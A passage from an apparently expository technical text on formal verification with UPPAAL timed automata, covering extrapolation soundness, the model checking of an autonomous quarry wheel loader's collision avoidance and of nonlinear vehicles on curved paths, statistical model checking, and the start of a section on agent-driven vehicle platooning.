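A user can easily check a counterexample by replaying it step by step against the model. When UPPAAL confirms a query, there is nothing to replay, so the user has to rely on the algorithm, which has been wrong before, and on the program implementing it correctly.

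Tools had used extrapolation since the late 1990s. In papers from 2003 and 2004, Patricia Bouyer gave the first complete proof that it is sound for models that compare clocks only with constants. She also found that it can fail when a guard compares the difference between two clocks with a constant, as in x − y < 5.

Bouyer's counterexample has four clocks and a loop. In every run that reaches a certain location, x₂ − x₁ equals x₄ − x₃. The next edge requires x₂ − x₁ > 2 and x₄ − x₃ < 2, so no run can take it. The matrix stores this equality only indirectly, through two other differences, x₄ − x₂ and x₃ − x₁, which both equal 2k + 5 after k rounds of the loop. When k is large, extrapolation discards these numbers because they exceed every constant in the model. The equality is then lost, and the checker wrongly reports that a run can take the edge. Bouyer proved that no extrapolation with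 a finite number of possible results can avoid this error on this model.

The error amounts to an over-approximation, so a proof of `A[] not V.Collided` remains valid. But for `E<> V.AtGoal`, the checker could report that a vehicle can reach its goal when it cannot.

Early repairs rewrote the model to remove such guards, which made it larger. UPPAAL now has a separate extrapolation setting, Difference, which its documentation says is used whenever a model or query compares clock differences. Bouyer and colleagues favour leaving the zones unchanged. Before adding a zone, the checker tests whether an earlier zone can match every step possible from the new one, and drops the new one if so. On Bouyer's counterexample, the search at the critical location then stops at the second zone and never takes the forbidden edge. This test is as fast as plain inclusion when the model has no guards on clock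 differences. With such guards it is NP-complete and therefore slow in the worst case, though heuristics have worked well in experiments.

TChecker, an open-source tool by Bouyer's co-authors and colleagues, implements most of these methods. A translator converts a subset of UPPAAL's models into TChecker's format, so a user can check an important query with two separate programs. The second check is useful because only UPPAAL's matrix library and parser have published source code.

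Simon Wimmer built Munta, a checker for timed automata, and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Munta's users don't have to trust the search algorithm or its code, only Isabelle/HOL and the software that compiles and runs the checker.

Checking the result of a search is less demanding than checking the program that produced it, and the passed list can serve as evidence. In the robot example, a checker only has to confirm that the first of the five zones contains the initial state, that every edge from a listed zone leads into a listed zone, and that none of the five contains a state in which the obstacle has arrived and the robot has not stopped.

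## An autonomous wheel loader in a quarry

A wheel loader is a heavy vehicle that carries rock in a bucket at its front. In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Wheel Loader by Model Checking* (2018), Gu, Marinescu and colleagues used UPPAAL to check the design of a driverless loader. It carries rock from a stone pile to a crusher and returns for the next load, in a quarry that also contains people, other machines, holes and signs. The case came from the manufacturer Volvo Construction Equipment. Gu and colleagues note in their talk slides that the existing prototype had no collision avoidance, so they were checking a control system at the design stage. The study did not cover digging or unloading.

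UPPAAL confirmed every requirement for a quarry in which the only other moving vehicle follows a fixed path. When that vehicle could move anywhere on the map, UPPAAL found a collision and a run in which the loader never reaches its destination.

### The control system

The loader has three computing units, connected by Ethernet, which run seven tasks.

| Unit | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Vision | detect obstacles with a laser scanner and a camera |
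| Control | read the loader's position; run the main task, which plans the route; calculate a new path around an obstacle |
| Execution | receive commands; carry them out through the steering and brakes; calculate the position from GPS and motion sensors |

The main task checks whether the next segment of the planned route leads to a collision. If the segment is clear, the main task sends it to the execution unit. Otherwise it requests a way around the obstacle from the path task. If the path task finds one, it sends the new segment to the execution unit. If not, it sends a command to brake.

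The tasks communicate asynchronously, so a task sends its data and carries on without waiting for a reply. Because the sender doesn't detect lost messages, the receiver must use a clock to detect that nothing has arrived.

### The route planner and the dipole field

The main task plans the route with A*, a standard search algorithm for shortest paths. A* keeps a list of points that it has discovered but not yet examined, and always examines next the point n with the lowest value of

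f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the best known path from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the destination. The estimate steers the search towards the destination. A* plans around the static obstacles on the map, but it knows nothing about a truck that will drive across the route a minute later.

The loader uses the dipole flow field to avoid moving obstacles, an algorithm that Trinh, Ekström and Cürüklü (2018) describe in *Toward Shared Working Space of Human and Robotic Agents*. The algorithm treats the surroundings as a field of forces and steers the vehicle in the direction of the total force. One part of the field, the static flow field, is always present. In the version Gu and colleagues used, it consists of an attraction to the goal, proportional to 1/D², and a repulsion from static obstacles, proportional to 1/d², where D is the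 distance to the goal and d is the distance to the obstacle.

The other part, the dipole field, treats every moving object as a small magnet that points in the direction of travel. The strength of the magnet, called its moment, is proportional to the object's velocity, so **m** = k **v**. If **m₀** and **mᵢ** are the moments of the two objects, **r** is the vector between them and d is their distance, the force on the vehicle is proportional to

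(1/d⁵) [ (**m₀**·**r**) **mᵢ** + (**mᵢ**·**r**) **m₀** + (**m₀**·**mᵢ**) **r** − 5 (**m₀**·**r**)(**mᵢ**·**r**) **r** / d² ].

Each term in the brackets grows in proportion to d, so the force falls as 1/d⁴ and drops to a sixteenth when the distance between the vehicles doubles. Each term also contains both moments, so the force is zero when either object stands still, and only the static part of the field can keep the loader away from a parked truck. Each term is a multiple of **m₀**, **mᵢ** or **r**. If two vehicles drive straight at each other, all three vectors lie on one line, and so does the force. It can then slow the vehicles or push them back, but it can't push either one sideways.

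Trinh and colleagues reported that in simulations the algorithm prevented collisions and brought the vehicles to their goals. They also described how attraction and repulsion can cancel each other and trap a vehicle, a known weakness of force fields in general. Their method plans a complete path first, partly to avoid such traps.

### The quarry as a grid

Exhaustive checking in UPPAAL works with whole numbers, so Gu and colleagues modelled the quarry as a grid. Its coordinates run from 0 to 15 in both directions, and each point is either empty or occupied. The stone pile is at (1, 1) and the crusher at (14, 6). A static obstacle, two points wide and five high, blocks the direct line between the pile and the crusher. The moving obstacle occupies one point and starts at (9, 8).

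The loader moves from point to point along the edges and diagonals of the cells. It has three speeds, from 0 to 2. It starts slowly, staying at its first position for two periods of the main task, then for one, until it reaches full speed.

Restricting movement to edges and diagonals lengthens the routes. Without the wall, the shortest grid route from the pile to the crusher has five diagonal and eight straight moves, about 15.1 cells in total, while the straight line measures 13.9. A* may also miss the shortest grid route. It guarantees finding one only if its estimate of the remaining distance, h(n), never exceeds the true distance. The slides by Gu and colleagues give h(n) as the Manhattan distance, the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances. From the pile to the crusher this is 18 cells, although a route around the wall is shorter than 17. None of the queries checks whether the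 route is the shortest, so longer routes affect productivity but not the safety results.

Gu and colleagues also simplified the forces. The model calculates them in whole numbers and compares the total on each axis with a threshold T. If the total along the x axis reaches T, the loader moves one point along that axis, and the same rule applies to the y axis. If T is 5 and the forces are 7 along x and 3 along y, the loader moves only along x. The rule in the study lists only moves that increase a coordinate, but the model must also contain the opposite moves, because its loader drives back to the pile.

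The model simplifies obstacle detection even further. Gu and colleagues let the loader read the grid directly and see everything within three cells, instead of modelling the recognition software. The loader therefore never misses an obstacle in range or detects one that isn't there. In a real quarry, dust, rain and darkness can hide a person from a camera, and Gu and colleagues list these conditions among the difficulties. The three-cell range also leaves little time to react. If the loader and another vehicle each move one cell per step towards each other, the gap shrinks from three cells to one after the first step, and they meet during the second.

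### The network of automata

The engineers had described each task in an activity diagram, a flow chart of actions and decisions. Gu and colleagues translated the diagrams by hand:

- An action became an edge with a function written in UPPAAL's C-like language.
- A decision became a location with several outgoing edges, whose guards stand for the possible answers.
- A call from one task to another became a synchronisation over a channel.

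They then added locations and invariants for the timing, which the diagrams lacked. For example, the main task waits seven time units at the start so that the tasks that report obstacles and positions can run first. If a function needs the loader's position and doesn't receive it before a clock reaches a limit, the function returns to its first location.

The finished network has 12 automata. Eleven represent tasks and functions, and one represents the moving obstacle. The network has 23 clocks, 49 global variables and 61 C functions, including A* and the dipole field. A full difference-bound matrix for 23 clocks is 24 by 24, so each stored zone can need up to 576 numbers.

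A C function on an edge runs in a single step and takes no model time. In the model, the A* search finishes the instant it begins, although it may take a while on a real processor. The timing results therefore assume that every calculation on the real loader fits within the task periods in the model.

### Four requirements and their queries

The requirements began as plain sentences. At the start, the loader must compute a route that avoids all known static obstacles. While driving, it must avoid static and moving obstacles and then return to its route. After a critical error, it must switch to a safety mode and stop all motion within a time limit that depends on the error. It must also complete its trip within 2,200 time units.

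Gu and colleagues turned these sentences into the queries below, all of which passed. "To crusher" and "to pile" are leads-to queries, which check that whenever the loader is at one end of the route and heading for the other, it eventually arrives.

| Requirement | Query | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial route | `E<> mainTask.Wait` | 2 | 0.11 s |
| | `A<> mainTask.Wait imply lenOfPathStack > 0` | 8,780 | 0.48 s |
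| | to crusher | 14,191 | 1.1 s |
| | to pile | 14,204 | 0.8 s |
| | `A[] forall(i:int[0,9]) currentPosition != staticObstacle[i]` | 8,780 | 0.49 s |
| Moving obstacle | `A[] currentPosition != currentObstacle` | 125,941 | 6.3 s |
| | to crusher | 227,646 | 14.0 s |
| | to pile | 192,406 | 10.7 s |
| Obstacle report lost | `error_start --> (SYSTEM_ERROR and reaction_time<=20)` | 91 | 0.25 s |
| Position message lost | `error_start --> (SYSTEM_ERROR and reaction_time<=15)` | 320 | 0.27 s |
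| Deadline | from the pile to the crusher and back with `gClock<=2200` | 590,326 | 36.6 s |

Before running the leads-to queries, Gu and colleagues used `E<>` queries to check that the conditions in the leads-to queries can occur, the usual precaution against vacuous results. "At the pile and heading for the crusher" is true at the start, so UPPAAL explored only one state. It found "at the crusher and heading for the pile" after exploring 2,339 states.

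### A query with the wrong operator

The second query in the table is meant to show that the loader has a route by the time its main task is ready to drive. The main task enters the location `Wait` once it has finished planning, and `lenOfPathStack` is the length of the stored route. But an `A<>` query only requires the implication to hold at some point in each run, and it holds at the start because the main task begins outside `Wait`. The query as printed therefore passes even if the loader never plans a route.

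Gu and colleagues seem to have checked a different query from the one they printed. UPPAAL could have confirmed the printed query after a single state, as it did for the condition that holds at the start. Instead it explored 8,780 states in 484 milliseconds. The `A[]` query about the static obstacle on the same map took the same number of states and 485 milliseconds. Judging by these figures, they probably ran `A[] mainTask.Wait imply lenOfPathStack > 0`, which does express the requirement, and printed the wrong operator. Gu's thesis, *Automatic Model Generation and Scalable Verification for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), reprints the study with the printed query unchanged.

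### Avoiding the other vehicle

The second map adds a vehicle that drives along a preset path and does not give way. Adding it increased the search from 8,780 states to 125,941, about 14 times as many, but UPPAAL needed only 6.3 seconds to show that the loader and the vehicle never occupy the same grid point. UPPAAL also confirmed that the loader still reaches the crusher and returns.

Gu and colleagues list the query about the static obstacle only for the map without traffic, where the loader has no reason to leave its planned route. On the second map, the loader could swerve away from a truck and hit the wall. The algorithm has a force that should prevent this, and checking the query on this map would probably have taken seconds.

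A shared grid point is also only an approximation of a collision in the real quarry. The model assigns each real position to the nearest point, so two machines whose centres are at 0.49 and 0.51 of a cell's width are almost in the same place but belong to neighbouring points and satisfy the query. The query also misses two machines that cross the same cell at the same time along its two diagonals, because they share neither a starting point nor an end point.

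The original query cannot rule out contact at any cell size. A safer query would require the positions to differ by at least two points on one of the axes. The real centres would then be at least one cell apart along that axis. If a cell is longer than a machine plus a margin for turning, proving this query would rule out contact.

### Two injected faults

For the third requirement, Gu and colleagues built faults into the model on purpose. In the fault-free model, UPPAAL confirmed that the variable `SYSTEM_ERROR` never becomes true. They then changed one task at a time:

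- In the first fault, the vision unit fails to report obstacles to the control unit. The loader must react within 20 time units.
- In the second, the message with the loader's position gets lost on the Ethernet link. The limit is 15 time units.

In both cases, the clock `reaction_time` measures the time since the fault, and UPPAAL confirmed that the system enters its error mode before the limit.

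Without a fault, the search of this map covers 125,941 states. With a fault, it ended after 91 states in one case and 320 in the other. The fault therefore probably strikes near the start of every run, and the loader freezes before it has gone far. If the fault could strike at any point of the trip, the search would also have to cover the trip up to each of those points, and would be at least roughly as large as the search without a fault.

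The reaction time depends mainly on how often the tasks run and how long they wait for data. Neither changes along the route, so the limits may well hold for later faults too. But the check doesn't cover a loader that loses its obstacle reports just as another vehicle approaches. To include that case, the modeller would keep the fault's edge enabled throughout the run, so that the fault can occur at any moment.

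The queries also check only that the error mode begins in time, while the requirement is that all motion stops within the limit. A loaded vehicle still rolls for some distance after it receives the command to stop, so checking that it stops in time would require a query about its speed.

### The deadline and the fastest trip

The deadline query took the longest, at 36.6 seconds and 590,326 states, probably because of the global clock `gClock`. The query compares this clock with 2,200, so extrapolation can discard very little. UPPAAL has to track the elapsed time for almost the whole trip, so situations that would otherwise count as one state become separate states.

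The limit is 2,200 milliseconds in the list of requirements but 2,200 time units in the results. A loader could not cross a quarry and return in 2.2 seconds, so the result is best read in the model's time units. The query covers only one round trip, because a second would start with the clock already close to the limit and could not finish in time.

UPPAAL gives no trace when a leads-to query passes, so Gu and colleagues used `E<>` queries to see what the loader does. The query `E<> currentPosition==pile and destination==pile` checks whether some run brings the loader back to the pile. UPPAAL returned a witness trace, whose positions give the loader's route. Gu and colleagues drew their maps from such traces, one for the empty quarry and one in which the loader drives around the other vehicle.

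UPPAAL's fastest trace for the same query takes 1,620 time units, which leaves 580 units before the deadline, but only for the best possible trip. The operator would learn more about the real margin from the slowest trip. A `sup` query on `gClock` could have returned that trip's duration, provided that the clock stops when the loader arrives.

### An obstacle that moves freely

All the results for the second map assume that the other vehicle starts at (9, 8) and follows a path that the modellers chose. UPPAAL checked every order and timing of events that the model allows with that path, but it checked no other path. The preset path contains only one of the more than a billion sequences of ten moves that are possible for a vehicle that can move in eight directions.

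Gu and colleagues also let the obstacle move arbitrarily within the map. They wrote that it then became "very difficult to satisfy the requirements", and UPPAAL produced two traces in which the loader fails.

The first is a livelock, in which a system keeps acting but makes no progress. The loader and the obstacle meet head-on and move back and forth on the same line forever. Gu explains in his thesis that when the vehicles are close, the repulsion outweighs the attraction of the goal and drives the loader back. As the gap widens, the repulsion fades until the attraction is stronger, and the loader drives forward again. Both forces lie on the same line, so neither turns the loader aside.

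Suppose the loader is at x = 5 and heading right, and the obstacle is at x = 9 on the same row. The gap is four cells, so the loader does not detect the obstacle and moves to 6 while the obstacle moves to 8. The gap is now two cells, and the repulsion sends the loader back to 5. If the obstacle also returns to 9, both are back where they started, and the same steps can repeat forever.

The vehicles never collide in this run, so `A[] currentPosition != currentObstacle` holds throughout. They also keep moving, so a deadlock check passes. The failure shows up only when checking that the loader eventually reaches the crusher.

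In the second trace, the obstacle keeps advancing and the loader retreats along the same line until both reach the edge of the map and stop. Gu and colleagues do not explicitly identify this as the collision UPPAAL found, but it is the only other failure they describe. They attribute it to their assumption that the obstacle never gives way.

The grid makes both failures more likely than they would be in a quarry. On real ground, two vehicles are hardly ever exactly in line, and even a small offset produces some sideways force. The model ignores any force below the threshold T, so it treats many slightly offset encounters as exactly head-on. But the formula itself is also weak, because it gives no sideways force in a head-on encounter and only a little in a nearly head-on one. This is a problem on narrow quarry roads, where machines do meet head-on.

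Gu and colleagues suggest fixing this by changing the algorithm so that the loader turns at an angle and passes behind the obstacle instead of being pushed away by it. The added sideways movement would end the livelock with a vehicle that keeps to its line, and let an advancing vehicle go past. They offer this as a possible solution and do not report checking the changed algorithm.

The repair alone could not make the queries pass for an obstacle that moves arbitrarily, because no controller can meet the requirements against every such obstacle. The obstacle may drive to the crusher and stay there, so that the loader either never arrives or causes a collision. It may also copy each of the loader's sidesteps and, if it is as fast as the loader, force the loader into a corner. Part of the failure therefore comes from the environment model, which now includes drivers who deliberately chase the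 loader.

A more useful model would assume less about the other vehicle than a preset path does, but more than arbitrary movement does. The other vehicle could choose among several roads and start at any time, but would have to stop within a given distance of the loader and leave the crusher after a while. Dinh and Holvoet's procedure for their drone is one way to find such limits. For the quarry, it would produce a list of rules that the site manager could compare with how people actually drive there.

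In *Towards a Two-layer Framework for Verifying Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Gu and colleagues modelled the same loader with continuous motion and replaced the proof with statistical model checking. The model had two moving obstacles set in advance and a third that appeared at random during the run. After 36 runs, the estimated probability of a trip without collision was between 0.902606 and 1, with 95 per cent confidence.

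The Clopper–Pearson method gives exactly this lower limit when all 36 runs succeed, so the simulations evidently contained no collision. With so few runs, however, the result is also compatible with a collision on almost one trip in ten. Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues returned to exhaustive checking in *Model Checking Collision Avoidance of Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicles*, this time for vehicles that move continuously.

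## Collision avoidance for vehicles on curved paths

A real wheel loader does not jump between grid points. Its position and heading change continuously, and a simple model describes them with three differential equations:

ẋ = v cos θ,  ẏ = v sin θ,  θ̇ = ω,

where x and y are the position, θ is the heading, v is the speed and ω is the rate of turning. If v and ω stay constant, the vehicle drives in a circle of radius v/ω. At 8 metres per second and half a radian per second, the radius is 16 metres. The control software also makes sudden changes, for example when it orders the vehicle to brake. A system that combines continuous motion with sudden changes is a hybrid system.

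Whether a hybrid system with nonlinear motion can reach a collision is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every such system. Timed automata avoid this difficulty because all their clocks grow at the same rate, and a zone keeps its simple form as time passes. Gu (2022), in *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems*, points out that nonlinear hybrid systems have no comparable abstraction. Engineers can still prove individual vehicles safe with a theorem prover, but a failed proof attempt does not produce a run that shows what went wrong.

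In *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicle Models*, Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues simplify the vehicle's motion in two steps so that they can still search automatically and get counterexamples. They replace the curve with the planned path, which consists of straight segments, and then check positions on that path only at regular time intervals. Two theorems give the conditions under which a proof for the simplified model also holds for the real curve.

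### From the curve to the planned path

A car cannot exactly follow a path made of straight segments, because it would have to change heading instantly at every corner. A tracking controller steers it back towards the plan. In *Fast and Guaranteed Safe Controller Synthesis for Nonlinear Vehicle Models*, Fan, Miller and Mitra (2020) showed how to calculate an upper limit on the tracking error, the distance between the car and its planned position at a given moment. They can calculate this limit before choosing the path's corners, or waypoints.

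The calculation needs a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy. It is zero when there is no error, and it cannot grow while the car follows a straight segment. For a simple car with a suitable controller, one such function is

W = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + (1 − cos e₃)/k,

where e₁ and e₂ are the position errors along and across the car's heading, e₃ is the heading error and k is a constant of the controller. At a waypoint the planned heading jumps, which can raise the last term by at most 2/k. If the position error is at most ℓ at the start, it is therefore at most √(ℓ² + 4i/k) on the i-th segment. With ℓ = 0.5 metres and k = 100 per square metre, the limit on the sixth segment is √(0.25 + 0.24) = 0.7 metres.

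Fan and colleagues used such limits to plan paths around fixed obstacles. Gu and colleagues added moving ones. Their first theorem has four conditions, in which L is a distance that the tracking error never reaches:

- The tracking error has a Lyapunov function, so that L exists.
- The planned path reaches a point in the goal area that lies at least L from the area's boundary.
- The planned path stays more than L away from every static obstacle.
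- The safety-critical segment of the planned path stays more than L away from the safety-critical segment of every moving obstacle's path.

The safety-critical segment runs from T time units before the present to T time units after it. Only this stretch around the vehicle's current position matters, because a truck that crosses the planned path 200 metres ahead is not yet a danger. The engineers choose T based on their knowledge of the vehicle.

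If the conditions hold, the real vehicle reaches the goal area without a collision. The vehicle is always less than L from the plan, and every obstacle is more than L from the plan, so the vehicle and an obstacle can never be at the same point. By the same reasoning, the vehicle ends inside the goal area.

### From the planned path to sampled positions

Gu and colleagues note that the problem remains undecidable even on straight segments, because an accelerating vehicle's position does not grow linearly with time. Their second step therefore updates the model only once per sampling period ε. A vehicle with position p, velocity v and acceleration a moves to p + (v + aε/2)ε, and its speed changes by aε up to a maximum. If the vehicle would pass a waypoint during a period, the model stops it there until the next period.

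Sampling creates a new danger, because an obstacle could cross the path between two samples. The second theorem rules this out with the condition

ε ≤ L/V,

where V is the obstacle's top speed and L is now the sum of two tracking-error limits, one for the vehicle and one for the obstacle. If the obstacle is more than L from the planned path at every sample, the theorem concludes that it is also more than L away between samples.

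Suppose the vehicle strays up to 0.7 metres from its plan and the obstacle up to 0.3 metres from its own, so L is 1 metre. If the obstacle's top speed is 5 metres per second, the sampling period may be at most 0.2 seconds, during which the obstacle covers at most 1 metre. It would have to cover more than 2 metres to cross a straight path while being more than 1 metre away at both samples. With a period of 0.5 seconds, it could cover 2.5 metres and cross the path between samples, so the check could miss a collision. The vehicle's own movement between samples doesn't cause missed collisions, because the check measures the distance to the whole stretch of path and not only to its end points.

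The model enlarges everything the vehicle has to avoid by the same 1 metre on every side, so it treats a rock 2 metres across as if it were 4 metres across. The goal area must be at least 2 metres wide.

The proof has a gap at corners because it assumes that an obstacle which comes within L between two samples must cross the planned path. This is true beside a long straight segment, but an obstacle can cut past the outside of a corner without crossing the path. In the example, it could be just over 1 metre from the corner at both samples and only about 0.87 metres away halfway between them. Enlarging the obstacles by √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12 metres, instead of 1 metre would close the gap.

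When there are several obstacles, the theorem defines L using the smallest of their tracking-error limits, which keeps the sampling period short enough to be safe. But the distance to an obstacle that can stray further from its course must allow for that obstacle's own, larger limit.

### The search in UPPAAL

The UPPAAL model has four kinds of automaton. The first updates the vehicle's position, speed and other quantities, the second makes the vehicle's decisions, the third sets each obstacle's starting values, and the fourth moves the obstacles. Nothing changes during a sampling period, and the automata update everything at the end of it in committed steps that take no time.

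Gu and colleagues used the exhaustive checker in UPPAAL STRATEGO but did not use the tool to compute strategies. This version of UPPAAL can call compiled C libraries, so they did not have to translate the avoidance algorithm into automata. Whenever the vehicle meets an obstacle, the checker runs the algorithm's actual code. This avoids mistakes in translation, but the library's output must depend only on its inputs. The search jumps between different runs, and a library that kept data from earlier calls would mix them up.

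The main queries are `A[] !collision` and `A<> controller.STOP`, which check that the vehicle never collides and always arrives. The model sets `collision` to true when an obstacle comes closer to the safety-critical segment than the tracking-error limits allow. A third query, `inf{appear}: distance`, returns the smallest distance to an obstacle in any run, so the designers can see how cautious the algorithm is.

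An obstacle may appear in any sampling period, head in any direction and change its target every N periods. To keep the search manageable, Gu and colleagues restrict where it can appear. Its distance from the safety-critical segment must be more than V·n·ε and at most V·m·ε, where n depends on the vehicle's physical limits and m on how often its sensors scan for obstacles. With the speed and period above, and with n = 5 and m = 20, obstacles appear between 5 and 20 metres from the segment. An obstacle further away could not reach the vehicle before the next scan.

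The inner limit excludes obstacles that no algorithm could avoid. This is reasonable for judging an algorithm, since otherwise every algorithm would fail, but it also excludes cases such as a person stepping out from behind a parked truck 3 metres ahead.

### Two faults in the avoidance algorithm

The tests again used the dipole flow field algorithm, which treats moving objects as magnets and had already failed on the quarry grid when the other vehicle moved freely. The original version failed in every scenario, and Gu and colleagues traced the failures to two faults.

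The first problem, which was new, occurred when the obstacle was slower than the vehicle. The field sometimes pulled the vehicle towards the obstacle until the two were too close. One possible explanation is that, in the force formula, reversing one vehicle's direction of travel reverses the force. So if two vehicles that meet head-on repel each other, a vehicle that catches up with a slower one ahead is attracted to it. The repair reverses the direction of the magnetic moments before the two get too close.

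The second was the head-on livelock from the grid study. In the new counterexample, the vehicle keeps retreating and returning until it stops at the edge of the map and the obstacle hits it. This model lets vehicles head in any direction, so the grid's coarse movement rules do not cause the livelock. The repaired algorithm makes the vehicle turn slightly when its heading is opposite to the obstacle's.

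Gu and colleagues go too far in writing that simulation or testing could not have detected these faults. A single test in which two vehicles drive straight at each other would probably have exposed the livelock.

### Results for the repaired algorithm

The checks ran on a server with 48 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. Travel times are in the model's time units.

| | Waypoints | Travel time | Obstacles | Possible obstacle speeds | No collision | Arrival |
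|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2 | 25 | 1 | 1 | holds; 547,617 states, 2.7 s | holds; 545,505 states, 5.5 s |
| S2 | 6 | 25 | 1 | 1 | holds; 411,747 states, 1.8 s | holds; 411,168 states, 3.6 s |
| S3 | 2 | 85 | 1 | 1 | holds; 3,222,290 states, 15.3 s | holds; 3,217,767 states, 31.8 s |
| S4 | 2 | 15 | 1 | 3 | holds; 12,317,809 states, 1.0 min | holds; 12,498,924 states, 2.1 min |
| S5 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 1 | fails; 1,398,011 states, 7.6 s | holds; 226,896,902 states, 43.2 min |

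In S1 to S3 the obstacle always drives at its top speed, so these proofs don't cover slower obstacles, although a slow obstacle exposed the first fault. S4 allows three speeds. It needs about 22 times as many states as S1 even though the trip is shorter.

The figures for S3 are the sums of three separate checks, which cover 30, 30 and 25 time units of the trip. Gu and colleagues cut the trip at points where the vehicle drives straight at constant speed. Joining the three proofs is valid only if each part ends in the state from which the next one starts. If an obstacle from the first part is still beside the vehicle at the cut, or has forced it off its path, the second check starts from a different state than the one in which the first part ended.

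The repaired algorithm still fails with two obstacles, and Gu and colleagues leave that problem to later work. The arrival query holds in S5 only because the modelled vehicle keeps driving after a collision, so the result does not mean that the vehicle arrives undamaged. They modelled it this way to see whether the algorithm brings the vehicle back to its route after a detour.

### Counterexamples that may be false

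The model can report a collision when the real vehicle would not hit anything. It sets `collision` to true whenever an obstacle comes within L of the planned path, but the real vehicle may be off that path. In the numerical example, an obstacle might pass 0.6 metres to the left of the planned path while the vehicle is 0.2 metres to the right of it. `collision` becomes true even though the real gap is 0.8 metres. The model also treats a 1.8-metre gap between two rocks as closed, because it extends each rock 1 metre into the gap.

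Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the two problems are not equivalent, but they give no procedure for separating false alarms from real ones beyond plotting the traces and examining them. This was enough for the two repaired faults, because a vehicle that steers towards an obstacle or retreats until it is hit has a faulty algorithm, whatever the exact distances. They do not describe a trace for S5, so the violation there could be a real crash or only a pass closer than L.

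An engineer could check such a case by replaying the obstacle's movements from the trace against the original differential equations. A collision in any replay confirms the fault, but replays without one do not prove the algorithm safe, because the vehicle's tracking error may differ on another trip.

### What the proof still assumes

The tracking-error limit comes from outside the UPPAAL model. Fan and colleagues leave the tracking controller to engineers who know the vehicle, and the calculation with the Lyapunov function assumes that the equations of motion are accurate. If the wheels slip on wet gravel and the vehicle strays further than L, the proof no longer covers it. Both theorems treat vehicles as points, so the engineers must enlarge the obstacles further to account for the length and width of both machines.

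The obstacle has considerable freedom in this model, but it must stay within its top speed and its own tracking-error limit, and it must hold its course for several periods at a time. The proofs also cover only one moving obstacle at a time.

In the model, the sensors detect every obstacle within their range and measure it without error. The avoidance library receives each detected obstacle's position, speed, acceleration and heading, together with the map of static obstacles. As in the grid model, the algorithm computes its answer in zero time.

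Finally, the library exchanges positions, speeds and headings as integers, while the theorems use real numbers. Neither theorem provides the extra margin needed to cover rounding errors.

### Estimating the risk from random runs

Statistical model checking avoids the two-step reduction because it can simulate the differential equations directly. In their earlier two-layer study, Gu and colleagues gave the loader's automaton separate locations for standing still, accelerating, driving at constant speed and braking, each with its own equations. During acceleration, for example, the speed changes at the rate (F − kM)/M, where F is the driving force, M is the loader's mass and k is a friction coefficient.

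The loader drove on a 55 by 55 map with five static obstacles besides the three moving ones. A separate automaton checked the distances at short, regular intervals and recorded a collision when the loader came within 0.8 units of an obstacle. The query `Pr[<=110]([] !collided)` estimates the probability that no collision occurs within 110 time units.

The 36 collision-free runs gave the interval already described, from about 0.90 to 1. Queries about arriving in time and following the planned route gave the same interval. Raising the lower limit to 0.99 would take 368 runs without a collision, and raising it to 0.999 would take 3,688.

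An algorithm that causes a collision on one trip in a hundred would have about a 70 per cent chance of passing 36 random runs. The estimate also depends on how the simulator draws delays and obstacles. Gu and colleagues used uniform distributions for the delays, but drivers in a real quarry may behave differently. Faults that need a precise alignment, such as the head-on livelock, are especially easy to miss when the simulator chooses directions and starting points at random.

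The dipole algorithm had passed these 36 simulation runs before it failed every scenario in the exhaustive check. The two tests used different maps, obstacles and definitions of a collision, so they are not exactly comparable. Still, the results show that passing 36 runs is weak evidence of how an algorithm handles the worst encounter.

Gu recommends statistical checking when obstacles behave according to known probabilities, and exhaustive checking when they may appear at any time and move in any direction. The two methods can also be combined. Gu and colleagues propose, as future work, using statistical checking for encounters in which an obstacle comes closer than L without necessarily hitting the vehicle.

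## A platoon of vehicles driven by decision-making agents

A platoon is a line of vehicles that travel close together on a motorway. A professional driver controls the first, and the others follow automatically. The short gaps save fuel and road space but leave little time to react. The vehicles also have to agree on what each will do, whereas the quarry loader avoids other vehicles without communicating with them. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) checked a platoon design with a normal gap of about 5 metres, which a vehicle at 25 metres per second covers in 0.2 seconds.

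The researchers wanted to know whether the software in a vehicle could ever decide to do something unsafe, and whether the whole platoon would complete its manoeuvres in time. No single checker could answer both questions, so they used two checkers and a theorem that combines the results. The journal version, *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), adds a partly automatic way to derive the UPPAAL model from the software.

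### Joining and leaving

The leader coordinates all changes to the platoon. A vehicle joins in the middle as follows:

1. It sends the leader a request with the position it wants.
2. If the platoon has not reached its maximum length, the leader tells the vehicle behind that position to open a gap of about 17 metres.
3. When the gap is open, the leader sends the joining vehicle an agreement.
4. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand.
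5. Automatic speed control takes over and the vehicle closes up. At less than 20 metres from the vehicle ahead, automatic steering takes over too, and the vehicle reports to the leader.
6. The leader tells the vehicle behind to close its gap to about 5 metres, and then confirms that the join is complete.

To leave the platoon, a vehicle asks the leader for permission, falls back from the vehicle ahead, returns control of speed and steering to its driver, changes lane and reports that it has left.

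The leader handles one request at a time because two manoeuvres can interfere. Suppose one vehicle falls back to leave while the vehicle behind it falls back to let another one in. If the first vehicle leaves early, the two gaps merge into one very long gap. The platoon may then try to close it and hit the joining vehicle.

### An agent with beliefs, goals and plans

In each vehicle, conventional controllers manage speed, steering and distance. A separate program, the agent, decides when to request a place in the platoon, change lane or switch the controllers on. It follows the belief-desire-intention model. Its beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, argue for this kind of agent because its reasons for acting are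 explicit, so engineers can check why it acts as well as what it does.

Kamali and colleagues wrote the agent in Gwendolen, a language designed for such programs. A Gwendolen plan consists of a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and a list of actions. The goal of joining triggers six plans:

| What the agent believes | What it does |
|---|---|
| no agreement yet | sets speed and steering to manual, sends a request and waits for an agreement |
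| agreement, but not yet in the new lane | keeps both manual, starts the lane change and waits for it to finish |
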